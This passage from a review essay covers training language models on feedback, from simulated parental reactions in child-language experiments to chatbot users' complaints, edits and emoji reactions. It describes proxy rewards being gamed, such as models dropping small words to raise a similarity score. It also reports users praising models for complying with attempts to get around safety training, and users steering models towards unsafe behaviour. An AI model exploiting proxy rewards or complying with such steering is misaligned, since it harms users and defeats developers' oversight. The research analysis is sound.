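Liu and colleagues think the reward works because parents, as competent speakers, are less likely to reuse badly formed structures, even when they aren't trying to teach. That makes it plausible that many children get this signal. But the signal is less like a correction, because a model that learns which structures adults are likely to reuse is learning mostly from positive evidence. The gain from clarification requests is smaller, but it is better evidence that a learner can use signs of failure.

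The result for acknowledgements is harder to interpret. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children’s Grammatical Errors* found that parents acknowledge grammatical utterances more often, so acknowledgements contain some information about grammar. The reward model may not have extracted enough of it, or the effect may be real but too small to detect, since an estimate of 1.7 points isn't far below the 3.1 points for clarification requests after 10 million words. When Liu and colleagues combined the two signals, the gain was 3.3 points after 1 million words, less than with clarification requests alone.

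Rewarding warmth made utterances longer, as in "and then i will put it in it". Length alone probably doesn't explain the harm, because the estimates adjust for it, although longer sentences do have more room for errors. A warm reply may simply depend on what the child is talking about. Liu and colleagues suggest that warmth encourages children to vocalise more, which could help their pronunciation even if it doesn't help their grammar.

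### How staying on topic can reward a mistake

The reward for staying on topic did the most damage. Liu and colleagues had expected it to help, because a parent can respond to a child's meaning only if the sentence was clear enough to understand. They suggest it did harm because parents also stay on topic when they reformulate an error. A parent might answer "he falled" with "He fell?", which is very close in meaning, but answer a correct "he fell" with "shall we get you a plaster?", which is less similar. A reward model trained on these exchanges would learn to give "he falled" the higher score.

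The correction would then work as approval, as it did for the language students who took recasts for agreement. Unlike those students, who heard the correct form, the language model gets only a number, so it can't learn that the parent changed the verb.

The way Liu and colleagues measured topical relevance could also explain the results. They used a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the two lists. These lists tend to depend strongly on content words like "lion" and "flower" and only weakly on words like "is" and "a", so a model could raise its reward by adding content words and dropping the rest. Liu and colleagues found that this reward increased the use of content words, and the model's utterances included "he a lion" and "a big flower red".

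As a first check that needs no new training, researchers could compare the similarity scores of parents' replies to grammatical utterances in the recordings with those of replies to ungrammatical ones. If reformulations are the cause, the replies to ungrammatical utterances should score higher, and the difference should disappear when researchers leave out reformulations.

They could then train a new reward model without the reformulations. If the harm disappeared, that would support Liu and colleagues' explanation. If the language model still dropped small words, the similarity measure would be the more likely cause. They could also train a reward model that treats reformulations as a bad sign and other relevant replies as a good one. This should improve grammar if reformulations identify errors as reliably as Chouinard and Clark believed, although parents also reword correct sentences.

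### Artificial partners

Parents in recordings can't respond to what a model says, so a reward model has to stand in for them. Other researchers have replaced the parent with a second language model that takes part in the training.

An early example is *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024), which trained a student model starting from random weights. In each interactive step, the student and a fully trained teacher model both completed a sentence from its first five tokens (words or parts of words). PPO then trained the student on both versions. Between interactive steps, the student did three steps of ordinary next-word prediction.

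The reward depended on the student's age, measured in training steps. A separate model estimated the step n̂ at which a typical model would produce such a sentence, and the reward at step n was

r = log(n̂ / n)

A sentence typical of step 5,000 therefore earns a student log 10, or about 2.3, at step 500, but −2.3 at step 50,000. Like the people who trained virtual dogs, this teacher grades more experienced learners more strictly.

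Ma and colleagues measured how long the student took to get halfway from its worst to its best predictions of common words. On a collection of text meant to resemble what children hear, the averages were:

| Training | Steps to the halfway point |
|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | about 870 |
| With the student's own attempts | about 790 |
| With the teacher's versions | about 400 |
| With both | about 130 |

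Scoring the student's own attempts hardly helped unless the student also received the teacher's versions. Getting both resembles the contrast Saxton thought children need, but the student may also have benefited from extra text produced by a model that had trained ten times as long. When Ma and colleagues kept 40 chosen words out of the teacher's versions, the student learned those words more slowly. Students without feedback eventually caught up. The experiment measured how quickly the models learned words, so it doesn't show that feedback helps them drop grammatical errors.

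In 2025, Lennart Stöpler and others tried rewarding a model for being understood. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) describes the setup: a speaker model summarised a passage, a listener model tried to answer a question using only the summary, and the speaker earned a reward if the answer was right. The speaker's behaviour changed, but its scores on language tests didn't improve.

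This is unsurprising, because a listener can work out who ate the cake from "dog eat cake". The need to be understood therefore gives a speaker little reason to learn correct grammar.

Padovani and colleagues trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, then tried several methods on it. One was DPO, which they used to teach the model to prefer a child's real reply over a randomly chosen utterance of the same length. Its accuracy on new pairs of this kind rose from 64.3% to 68.4%. When a larger language model wrote the preferred replies instead, accuracy reached only 64.9%. Neither version improved on BLiMP or Zorro. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because the preferred replies came from children who were still making mistakes, and the rejected ones were wrong only because they were irrelevant.

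They also used PPO with four different rewards. These rewarded the model for sharing words with a larger model's reply, resembling that reply in meaning, getting a high rating from another language model, or producing text to which the larger model assigned a high probability. All four made the model slightly worse at picking the real reply and slightly lowered its Zorro score.

The reward for probable replies depended on how many of the larger model's ten replies to each of the parent's remarks were less probable than the small model's own. Training raised that number from about six to about eight, but the small model's grammar score on Zorro fell from 65.5% to 63.7%. This may be because the reward used the probability of the whole reply, which falls with each extra word and so favors short, predictable replies. Padovani and colleagues didn't search for the best training settings, and some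 of their runs were unstable, so better versions of these rewards might do less harm.

Other teams have had similar trouble. The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on a limited amount of text, closer to what a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) announced a new track for models that interact with a teacher. At that year's workshop, *Once Upon a Time* (2025) described a student model that got feedback on its stories. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), none of the interactive entries beat the models in the main text-only track, and the organisers dropped the separate interactive track.

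A competition gives only weak evidence about whether feedback helps, because the entries differ in many other ways. Padovani and colleagues' model, for example, had learned only from conversations, while the tests cover a wider range of English. Nikolaus and Fourtassi's comparison of the same model with and without feedback is more informative. But both kinds of evidence indicate that feedback so far hasn't been an easy way to improve results on grammar tests.

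### What this says about children and about RLHF

Parents' reactions probably contain usable information about grammar, because training on clarification requests made the language model's sentences more grammatical. One doubt about the recordings was that parents might say "what?" mainly because children mumble. But a model that produces text can't mumble, so if the requests reflected only unclear speech, training on them would be unlikely to improve its grammar.

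A child might not be able to extract the same information from parents' reactions. The reward models learned from the pooled conversations of many families, while a child has only its own. The reward models in Liu and colleagues' experiment also started from DeBERTa, a language model that Microsoft had trained on far more words than any child hears, which gave them a head start in grouping similar sentences.

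The models also make different mistakes from children. Liu and colleagues limited their model's vocabulary to words that appeared at least twice in the parents' speech, so it could hardly produce "mouses" or "falled". Its errors were more like "he is the name of the little girl". We therefore can't learn much from the experiment about how children stop using the overgeneralised forms at the centre of the debate over negative evidence.

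The most useful result for RLHF is that the same conversations improved or damaged the models' grammar depending on which part of the parent's reply the researchers counted as approval. Counting warmth or relevance made the models worse, even though both seem like reasonable signs that a parent is satisfied. More initial training reduced the harm but didn't remove it. The models are tiny, so the effects may differ in size for a chatbot, but a developer who chooses a convenient sign of satisfaction faces the same risk.

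*LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) treats a language model trained only on text as an idealised statistical learner, and RLHF as idealised feedback on language. The paper argues that text-only training shows how much a learner can get from examples alone, while RLHF shows how feedback brings the learner's language closer to that of a community. It also cites experiments in which adults needed feedback to learn complex structures in an artificial language.

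Their own evidence comes from two of OpenAI's older models, davinci, which was trained without RLHF, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with it. Both had to continue phrases such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People find this sentence type difficult because the noun nearest the verb is plural. Across nine sentence types, the correlation between the model's success and people's was −0.04 for davinci and 0.86 for text-davinci-003. But on phrases like the one about the dog, davinci was 97% accurate and text-davinci-003 only 28%.

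So the model with RLHF was more like people partly because it made more mistakes. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues suggest that annotators may have unknowingly preferred answers with these mistakes. They call the results preliminary, and say that feedback probably isn't why people make them. The correlation only measures whether the same sentences were relatively hard for the model and for people, so people may still have got most of the hard ones right.

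The comparison also can't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model trained on code as well as text, which could have changed how the model handled the task. Even if RLHF was responsible, the result would support only part of the argument, by showing that a fairly small amount of feedback can override patterns learned from a huge amount of text. It wouldn't show that feedback helps a learner find out what is ungrammatical, because "The dog with the cats are" is an error by the community's own standards.

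### Whether speaking better counts as learning what is wrong

A model that produces fewer ungrammatical sentences has, in one sense, learned what not to say. Liu and colleagues point out that negative evidence should have this effect, because its main hypothesised role is to make learners abandon incorrect options. But a model can also make fewer mistakes by avoiding difficult sentences.

Suppose half of a model's utterances are simple ones like "that is a duck", of which 95% are correct, and the other half are harder ones, of which 65% are correct. Overall, 80% are correct. If training raises the share of simple utterances to 70% and changes nothing else, the total becomes

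0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 65% = 86%

This six-point gain is as large as the one from structural alignment after 10 million words, yet the model is no better at either kind of sentence. Adjusting for length would remove only part of such an effect, because some short sentences can be harder than long ones. Liu and colleagues' examples of grammatical utterances from the structural-alignment model include "he is a turtle", "you are a good boy" and "i am a monkey". These are what one would expect from a model that relies on a safe pattern, though four or five examples prove little.

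A model that stops producing incorrect sentences inevitably loses some variety. Liu and colleagues note that the artificial grammar reward produced relatively little variety but still gave the clearest gains on the minimal-pair tests. Less varied speech can therefore accompany better knowledge of grammar. The rewards based on parents' reactions, however, improved only the speech.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem would lead one to expect this combination. A learner can produce correct strings without knowing the boundary between correct and incorrect ones, and minimal-pair tests use strings near that boundary. A model could produce good sentences in everyday conversation and still give too much probability to an error when the topic requires an unfamiliar construction.

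The tests may also have missed some of what the models learned. Many of children's errors are omissions, and Fourtassi observes that BLiMP and Zorro don't target them. A reward model trained on children's conversations could have taught a language model that "he a lion" is wrong without affecting its judgement of "The dog in the park are jumping". Liu and colleagues therefore think it is too early to conclude that the models learned no general rules, and they propose building new tests from the errors that children and models make.

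A test could compare the probabilities of sentences like "he is a lion" and "he a lion", using nouns that never appeared in the PPO training. If feedback made the incorrect version less likely relative to the correct one, the model would have learned something about the error that extends to new sentences. If both versions became less likely but their ratio stayed the same, the model would have learned to avoid the construction without learning which version is wrong.

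## What users' replies in chat logs contain and whether training on them helps

Chatbot users, like parents, usually react because they want something from the exchange, but they leave far more records. Researchers have mostly studied two public collections. WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in return for sharing their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, many from people testing the models rather than using them for a task.

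### Five kinds of reply

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* sorts users' feedback into five kinds. One of its authors read the first 300 LMSYS conversations in which the user wrote more than once and left out those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 pieces in total.

| What the user does | Example | Number found |
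|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer left out | "Can you provide a code solution for this?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Users told the model both that it was wrong and how to correct the error in only 18 of the 101 replies. The examples for rephrasing and correction are almost the same, which suggests that the kinds of feedback are hard to tell apart. A second annotator relabelled some of the conversations. The two annotators' agreement on whether a reply was feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When both saw feedback, they chose the same kind 79% of the time.

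The list doesn't cover errors that users ignore, and there may be many. In 100 conversations from a 2019 collection, annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 complaints.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a language model, Mixtral, search for the same five kinds of reply. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 (43%) matched the annotator's. Those 58 made up 57% of the feedback the annotator had found. Mixtral put only 38 passages in the right category, although it never confused praise with complaint. In the whole collection, it flagged about 174,000 passages as feedback, with about 15 complaints for each piece of praise. If it was equally accurate there, around 99,000 of those passages weren't feedback by the annotator's standard.

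Some of these false alarms are debatable. One user said "I am interested to know how you work", got a general description of language models, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?". Mixtral labeled the second message as a request for something missing from the answer, while the annotator labeled it as a new question. Liu, Zhang and Choi wrote better instructions for another model, GPT-4o-mini, but it still labeled only 49% of users' messages correctly. Current models would probably do better, though not on cases where people disagree.

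### When users complain and what they praise

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests later in a conversation. Another 27% were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, 5% were further attempts that added nothing, and 1% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback. Satisfied users tend to leave, so those still talking by then are largely people who haven't got what they wanted.

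Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message in 109 conversations and also found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback, mostly negative. Most of these conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so the figure is too high for chats in general. Refusals didn't explain the complaints, since fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and they were about equally common whether the user went on to complain, praise the answer or do neither.

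Users' praise is a less reliable sign of a good answer than it seems. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi read some of them and found users thanking the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these requests were attempts to get around a model's safety training, and the praise encouraged the model to go further. A reward model trained to predict praise in these conversations would give high scores to answers that developers most want to prevent.

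### Training on praise and complaints alone

The simplest way to use the replies is to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first trained three small models to imitate about 8,400 praised answers. A human annotator, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred the trained versions' answers in 69–82% of comparisons.

But the untrained versions had only learned to continue text, so almost any chat data would have improved them. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained the largest model on randomly chosen answers instead, it beat the untrained version in 64%, 68% and 75% of comparisons, according to three automatic evaluators. With praised answers, the figures were 70%, 72% and 78%. They rose to 74%, 75% and 79% when the training also included open complaints about errors and used KTO, which needs only a good or bad mark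 for each answer. The users' verdicts therefore helped, but most of the gain came simply from training on chat data.

Liu, Zhang and Choi tried KTO on Vicuna-7B, which could already chat. The model's score hardly changed on one benchmark and fell on another. This may be partly because the training rewarded the wrong kind of praise, but a complaint alone also provides little information for a model to learn from. They therefore turned to the content of the complaints.

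### Rewriting the answer in light of the complaint

Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for answers that users had complained about. It wrote one set using only the original requests, and another using the old answers and the complaints as well. They then trained two weaker models to give the new answers to the original requests. The table shows the results for requests from WildChat.

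| Training | MTBench: Vicuna | MTBench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26 | −19 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.2 | 5.1 | 24 | 12 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.2 | 6.0 | 29 | 56 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28 | 52 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23 | 32 |

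MTBench has 80 short questions that people wrote for the benchmark, while WildBench has 1,024 real tasks about five times as long. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints gave the best results on MTBench. On WildBench, showing them gave much worse results than hiding them and left Vicuna worse than before training. With requests from LMSYS, showing the complaints helped only Vicuna on MTBench and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench.

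Liu, Zhang and Choi offer two possible explanations. The extra information may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. Or a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit requests less closely, and WildBench requests tend to be explicit.

The second explanation is plausible because of how they built the training data. In the vegan pasta example, their method would pair the user's first request with a vegan recipe, so the model would learn to add a condition that isn't in the request. Such a guess may happen to please the user when the request is short and vague, but it is more likely to conflict with something in a request that runs to several paragraphs.

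A comparison of the new answers supports this. Those written with the complaint in view mostly answered a different request. When a reward model was given only the original request, it preferred them 9% of the time on WildChat and 19% on LMSYS. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 44% and 48%.

Jin and colleagues got better results from a similar method. They had a small Llama model rewrite its own answers after users asked for changes, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites. They also gave it a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from their other conversations. This deals with part of the vegan problem, because the model can learn to give vegan recipes to people whose history suggests they want them.

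Another language model compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's originals, taking each user's history into account. Before training, the model won 33% of the time. Training on rewrites that ignored the user's reply raised this to 46%, and training on rewrites that used it raised it to 52%. On AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark that involves no particular user, using the reply made almost no difference, with scores of 34.7 and 35.2. This would be expected if the replies mainly reflect what individual users want.

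The method also relied on a reward model to discard low-quality examples, including any rewrite that scored below the original. Without this filtering, the gain on the comparison with ChatGPT shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. But if a user notices a mistake that the reward model can't detect, the filter may discard the correction the policy would have learned the most from. Jin and colleagues had also replaced ChatGPT's responses in the training conversations with Llama's, so the users' complaints were about answers that Llama hadn't written.

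In a separate test on mathematics, simulated users only pointed out where an answer had gone wrong, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on answers rewritten in response to these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But people had already checked the solutions step by step, so the simulated users located errors much more reliably than most real users could.

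### Comparing probabilities with and without the reply

Kleine Buening and colleagues don't rewrite the answer at all. They calculate how the user's reply would have changed the probability of each token in the answer that the model gave:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, y_i is the answer's i-th token, y_<i is the tokens before it, and o is the user's reply. The same model π supplies both probabilities, but for the numerator its input also includes the user's reply and an instruction to use that reply as a guide. A positive A_i means the token looks better given the user's reply, so training makes it more likely, while a negative A_i makes it less likely.

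In the example about whether water is wet, the reply is "I said YES or NO only". The probabilities below are made up.

| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 60% | 66% | +0.10 |
| , | 50% | 2% | −3.22 |
| water | 90% | 85% | −0.06 |
| is | 95% | 94% | −0.01 |
| wet | 95% | 94% | −0.01 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, because the model should have stopped there. The probabilities of the later words hardly change, since a model that has already written "YES," will probably finish the sentence. If the probability of stopping after "YES" rises from 45% to 97%, its log-ratio is log(0.97/0.45), or +0.77, so training also pushes the model towards stopping.

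A penalty for the whole answer would have lowered the probability of "YES" too, without indicating where the lost probability should go. But the method can only use what the model has already learned. After a bare "That's wrong", the probability may move to another wrong answer, as it did in the example about Australia's capital.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its scores on all five main benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 2.6 points. When they trained it on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, its AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points, but its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell by 0.6. When a user's reply had nothing to do with the answer, such as "What is 27\*4?" after a request for an email, the log-ratios were close to zero, so irrelevant messages did little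 harm.

Training a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate ChatGPT's answers in the selected conversations cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while the log-ratio method raised it to 46.1, so the gains don't come from copying those answers. However, the method can't distinguish justified complaints from unjustified ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour by repeatedly responding as if that behaviour were what they wanted.

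Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tested the same method on feedback from simulated users and found little benefit. One model's average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6, and another's fell from 49.8 to 48.7. They argue that a reply often contains several messages that a model should learn from in different ways. A factual correction applies to every good answer to the request, a wish for a cooking analogy is an optional extra, and a request for an unrelated poem contains no feedback on the answer.

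When language models divided real users' replies in this way, only 18–19% of the parts were necessary for any correct answer, while 43–44% were optional and 38% were of no use. Li, Pan and colleagues trained a model's default behaviour only on the necessary corrections, and trained a separate component to decide when an optional change would suit a new request. Training on real feedback in this way raised one model's score on IFEval, a test of how exactly a model follows instructions, from 65.9% to 69.7%. Training both kinds of change into the default behaviour raised it to only 67.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the full system, because that system can revise an answer before giving it.

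### Learning in rounds

In the experiments above, all feedback from real people came from old conversations, so the trained models received no reactions from people to their new answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues and Li, Pan and colleagues also trained models on reactions to the models' new answers, but from simulated users. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people interact with the model again after each round of training. A person and the model saw the same ten abstract shapes, and the person described three to five of them for the model to select, over as many as 20 turns. The person might say "good", "not again" or "try again", or just go on to the next shape.

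After each round, a copy of the original model read the conversations and labelled each of the player model's moves as good or bad, based on what the person wrote next. This worked even though the original model was poor at the game, because recognising annoyance doesn't require knowing which shape looks like a bat. The researchers then retrained the player on all the moves so far. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. They also tested the original model again in the last round, and it won only 33% of its games, so the improvement wasn't due to people getting better at giving descriptions.

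The best version learned only from moves labelled good. Versions that also learned from moves labelled bad did worse, and one began producing nonsensical moves. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had too many possible moves for a complaint to be informative. If 500 moves are equally plausible, ruling one out still leaves 499, whereas approval of a move identifies a right one. This study is the best demonstration that a model can learn from implicit reactions to its own behaviour, but it mostly shows a model learning what to do rather than what not to do.

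Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on pairs of good and bad answers worked better than imitating the good ones alone. The two results are consistent if negative evidence is most useful when it comes with an alternative. Each rejected answer in Jin and colleagues' data was paired with a rewritten version, while rejected moves in the game came with no alternative.

The game also makes it unusually easy to learn from feedback. The person sees at once which shapes the model has selected and knows which ones are right, so no errors are hidden, and nobody wants the wrong shape. A user who asks a medical question may not notice errors in the answer, and may want an answer that is wrong.

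Reactions during a task can also help with credit assignment. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses each message from a simulated user to assess the agent's steps since the previous message, and combines this with a check on whether the whole task succeeded. Average performance across nine kinds of task improved, but most of the gain came from telecoms tasks, where the users' reactions were especially informative, and performance on some other tasks got worse.

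### Whether LLM judges miss the improvement

Most of these results depend on LLM judges, which are language models that score answers or decide which of two is better. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, published in September 2026, argues that such judges are biased against corrections and that this explains why Liu, Zhang and Choi found so little benefit. In its experiment, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B revised faulty answers with and without seeing feedback. A stronger Gemini model then checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

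| Problem and model | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted error, smaller model | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaint, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaint, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The planted errors were small changes to good answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes everyone. (For the smaller model, the paper's text gives 43% and 78% instead of the 49% and 81% in its tables.)

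In these cases, the researchers also varied how much the feedback revealed. The smaller model fixed 81% of errors when the feedback explained the solution, 66% when it only described the problem, and 60% when it only said that the answer was wrong. For both models, a bare "wrong" gave roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction. The learners of Spanish in Leeman's experiment gained little from being told of an error without hearing the correct form, but these models often already had the necessary information and needed only a prompt to recheck their answers. The test included no false complaints, so it doesn't show how often a model would replace a correct answer with a wrong one after a user objected to it.

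The researchers then asked an LLM judge to choose between the two revisions of each answer. For real complaints where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of the larger model's 215 cases and 54% of the smaller model's 274. For planted errors, it did so in 55% and 81% of cases, respectively.

When a planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the original in 97–99% of cases. But revisions differ in many ways at once, and those made without feedback changed the style more, which seems to have distracted the judge from the error. Blind spots shared by the judge and the model making the revisions probably contributed too. When the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions, it chose the right revision 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72% of the time for errors it could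 fix only with feedback.

So LLM judges seem to undervalue some corrections, which is a concern for any developer who uses them to filter feedback. But the study has several weaknesses as a reply to Liu, Zhang and Choi.

The measure of success on real complaints is whether the revision addressed what the user said, which favours a model that has read the complaint. If a user asks for a table, that model will produce one and the other model probably won't, even if a table makes the answer no better.

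The check was also unreliable on real complaints, where its kappa with a human annotator was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. If the annotator and the checking model each passed 70% of revisions, they would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 68%.

Errors like these can make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose both revisions solve the problem in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and the check misjudges a random 15% of revisions. It will pass the informed revision and fail the other in about 0.85 × 0.15 × 700 ≈ 89 of those pairs. These would count as cases where the judge should prefer the informed revision, even though both revisions are correct. The larger model had only 215 such cases in total, so 89 false ones would be a large share. The evidence from planted errors is therefore more convincing than the 34% figure.

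The study also filtered out much of the noise before training. Another model kept only the complaints that it classified as applying to anyone making the same request, which were 47.9% of the total, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions. Liu, Zhang and Choi had trained on complaints of every kind. If about half of complaints improve an answer only for the person who made them, both sides can be right, because feedback could be a poor training signal until it is carefully selected.

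A biased judge doesn't easily explain the difference between the MTBench and WildBench results either. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks with the same instructions. If it were biased against what models learn from complaints, it should have lowered the MTBench scores too, but there the complaints helped in three out of four comparisons. GPT-4 may have missed some improvements on WildBench because the questions are harder, but that would hardly turn a gain into a fall from 52 to 32.

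Finally, the researchers revised answers but didn't train a model. A model revising an answer can see the user's complaint, but a trained model has to answer new requests without one. A fairer test would be to train one copy of a model on revisions made with feedback and another on revisions made without it. Both models' new answers could then be checked by running code or comparing them with known solutions, so the result wouldn't depend on a judge's taste.

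### Learning from edits

When a user edits a model's response, the original and edited versions form the kind of pair that LLM judges handle best, because they differ in only one thing. Edits are also the closest that users come to the way a parent corrects a child by replying "he fell?" with the right form of the verb.

Suppose a model drafts "The meeting is on Thursday at three" and the user changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday". DPO compares the probabilities of the two versions. Because a language model calculates each word's probability from the words before it, "The meeting is on" has the same probability in both and cancels out. The difference comes from the changed word and any effect it has on the probability of "at three". The edit therefore locates the error and supplies the replacement, which the model would have to work out for itself if the user only complained. However, Razin and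 colleagues warn that on pairs this similar, DPO can make the preferred version less likely as well as the rejected one.

An edit also changes less than a model's rewrite would. Li, Pan and colleagues point out that a model correcting one fact may also alter the organisation and style, and training would then treat those changes as part of the correction.

It can still be unclear what a model should learn from an edit. "Tuesday" is right for this meeting, but a model that became more likely to write "Tuesday" in general would have learned nothing useful. If the user changes "Hey" to "Dear Ms Lee", the model might learn that this user likes formal emails, or only that Ms Lee does. In 2024, Ge Gao and others proposed learning the preferences behind users' edits, which is a more sensible aim than reproducing the edits word for word. Misra and colleagues' three uses of an edit, as an example,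 a comparison and a cost, don't resolve this ambiguity, because each starts from the changed text and not the user's reason for changing it.

The parts of a draft that a user leaves alone are weaker evidence than the parts she changes, because she may approve of them or may have stopped reading. People also edit only drafts worth saving, and will probably delete a hopeless one and write their own, so a model trained on edits learns most about answers that were nearly right.

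## What happened when products were trained on user behaviour

Most of the studies of chat logs trained models on reactions to answers that another model had written. A company with a live product can release a new version, record how users react to it and train on those reactions. Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have published accounts of doing so. eBay tested several customer signals on stored data.

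### Alexa and eBay

By 2019, Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, was learning from customers' rephrasings, as *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes. When Alexa hears "play maj and dragons", it finds nothing, and some customers then try "play imagine dragons". The researchers collected three months of such sessions from millions of customers. They counted a session as a failure if the customer said "stop" or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle the request, and as a success otherwise.

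The system scores each possible replacement for a request by multiplying two probabilities: the chance that customers who made the original request go on to make the replacement request, and the chance that the replacement then succeeds. Suppose 40% of people who ask for "maj and dragons" go on to say "play imagine dragons", which works 90% of the time. That replacement scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If another 20% say "play pop music" instead, which works 95% of the time, that request scores 0.19. The original almost never works, so Alexa replaces it with "play imagine dragons" for the next customer, without asking.

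Annotators judged 93.4% of a sample of 5,679 rewritten Alexa requests to be accurate. In a live test lasting more than two weeks, rewriting cut the rate of failed interactions by over 30%. Three months after the release, rewrites that significantly improved the result outnumbered those that significantly worsened it by 11.8 to 1. Rephrasing a request is usually enough because Alexa can find a song, for example, once it has the right words.

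The method goes wrong when customers settle for something else, because it treats their second choice as a correction. It rewrote "play carter five by lil wayne" as "play carter four by lil wayne", probably because the first request had often failed for a while and people had asked for a similar album instead. To limit such errors, Amazon removes any rewrite that leads to significantly more failures than the original request, but a customer who gets the wrong album and listens anyway doesn't count as a failure. Rewriting also changes the data for the next round, because customers are then reacting to the rewrite instead of their own request. Amazon's *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) found that ignoring this led to errors over time, and reported that a corrected method reduced defects by up to 31%.

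*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) compared two signals for training a model at eBay to translate product titles from English into Spanish. The first was 148,000 star ratings from customers. These did not correlate with the ratings of three bilingual experts, although the experts hardly agreed with each other either. Customers gave one star to a translated title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66 out of five. The customers may have been rating the picture, the product or the purchase instead of the translation.

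The second signal came from searches. A customer looking for a bicycle lock types "candado bicicleta" and clicks on a translated title. If that title uses "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock, the customer's query shows that "candado" would have been better. The reward goes to the individual words that match the query, so it also solves much of the credit assignment problem.

The table gives each model's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation.

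| What the training used | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No eBay titles | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Randomised ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Imitation of translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitation of a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
| Imitation plus the search reward | 34.52 |

Using the star ratings as rewards worked no better than using random numbers. Nearly all the improvement in BLEU came from training the model to imitate eBay's titles, regardless of how customers rated them. By contrast, adding the search reward raised the share of query words that appeared in the titles to 68%, compared with 63% for imitation alone and 46% at the start. (The paper's text puts the total rise at 12 points, but its figures show 22.) Kreutzer and colleagues had to combine this reward with imitation because, on its own, it would have taught the model to write titles containing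 only the customer's search terms.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on "love reactions", the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Thumbs-down reactions were correlated with users leaving, but the researchers didn't train on them.

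Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. The researchers then trained three new versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

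| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
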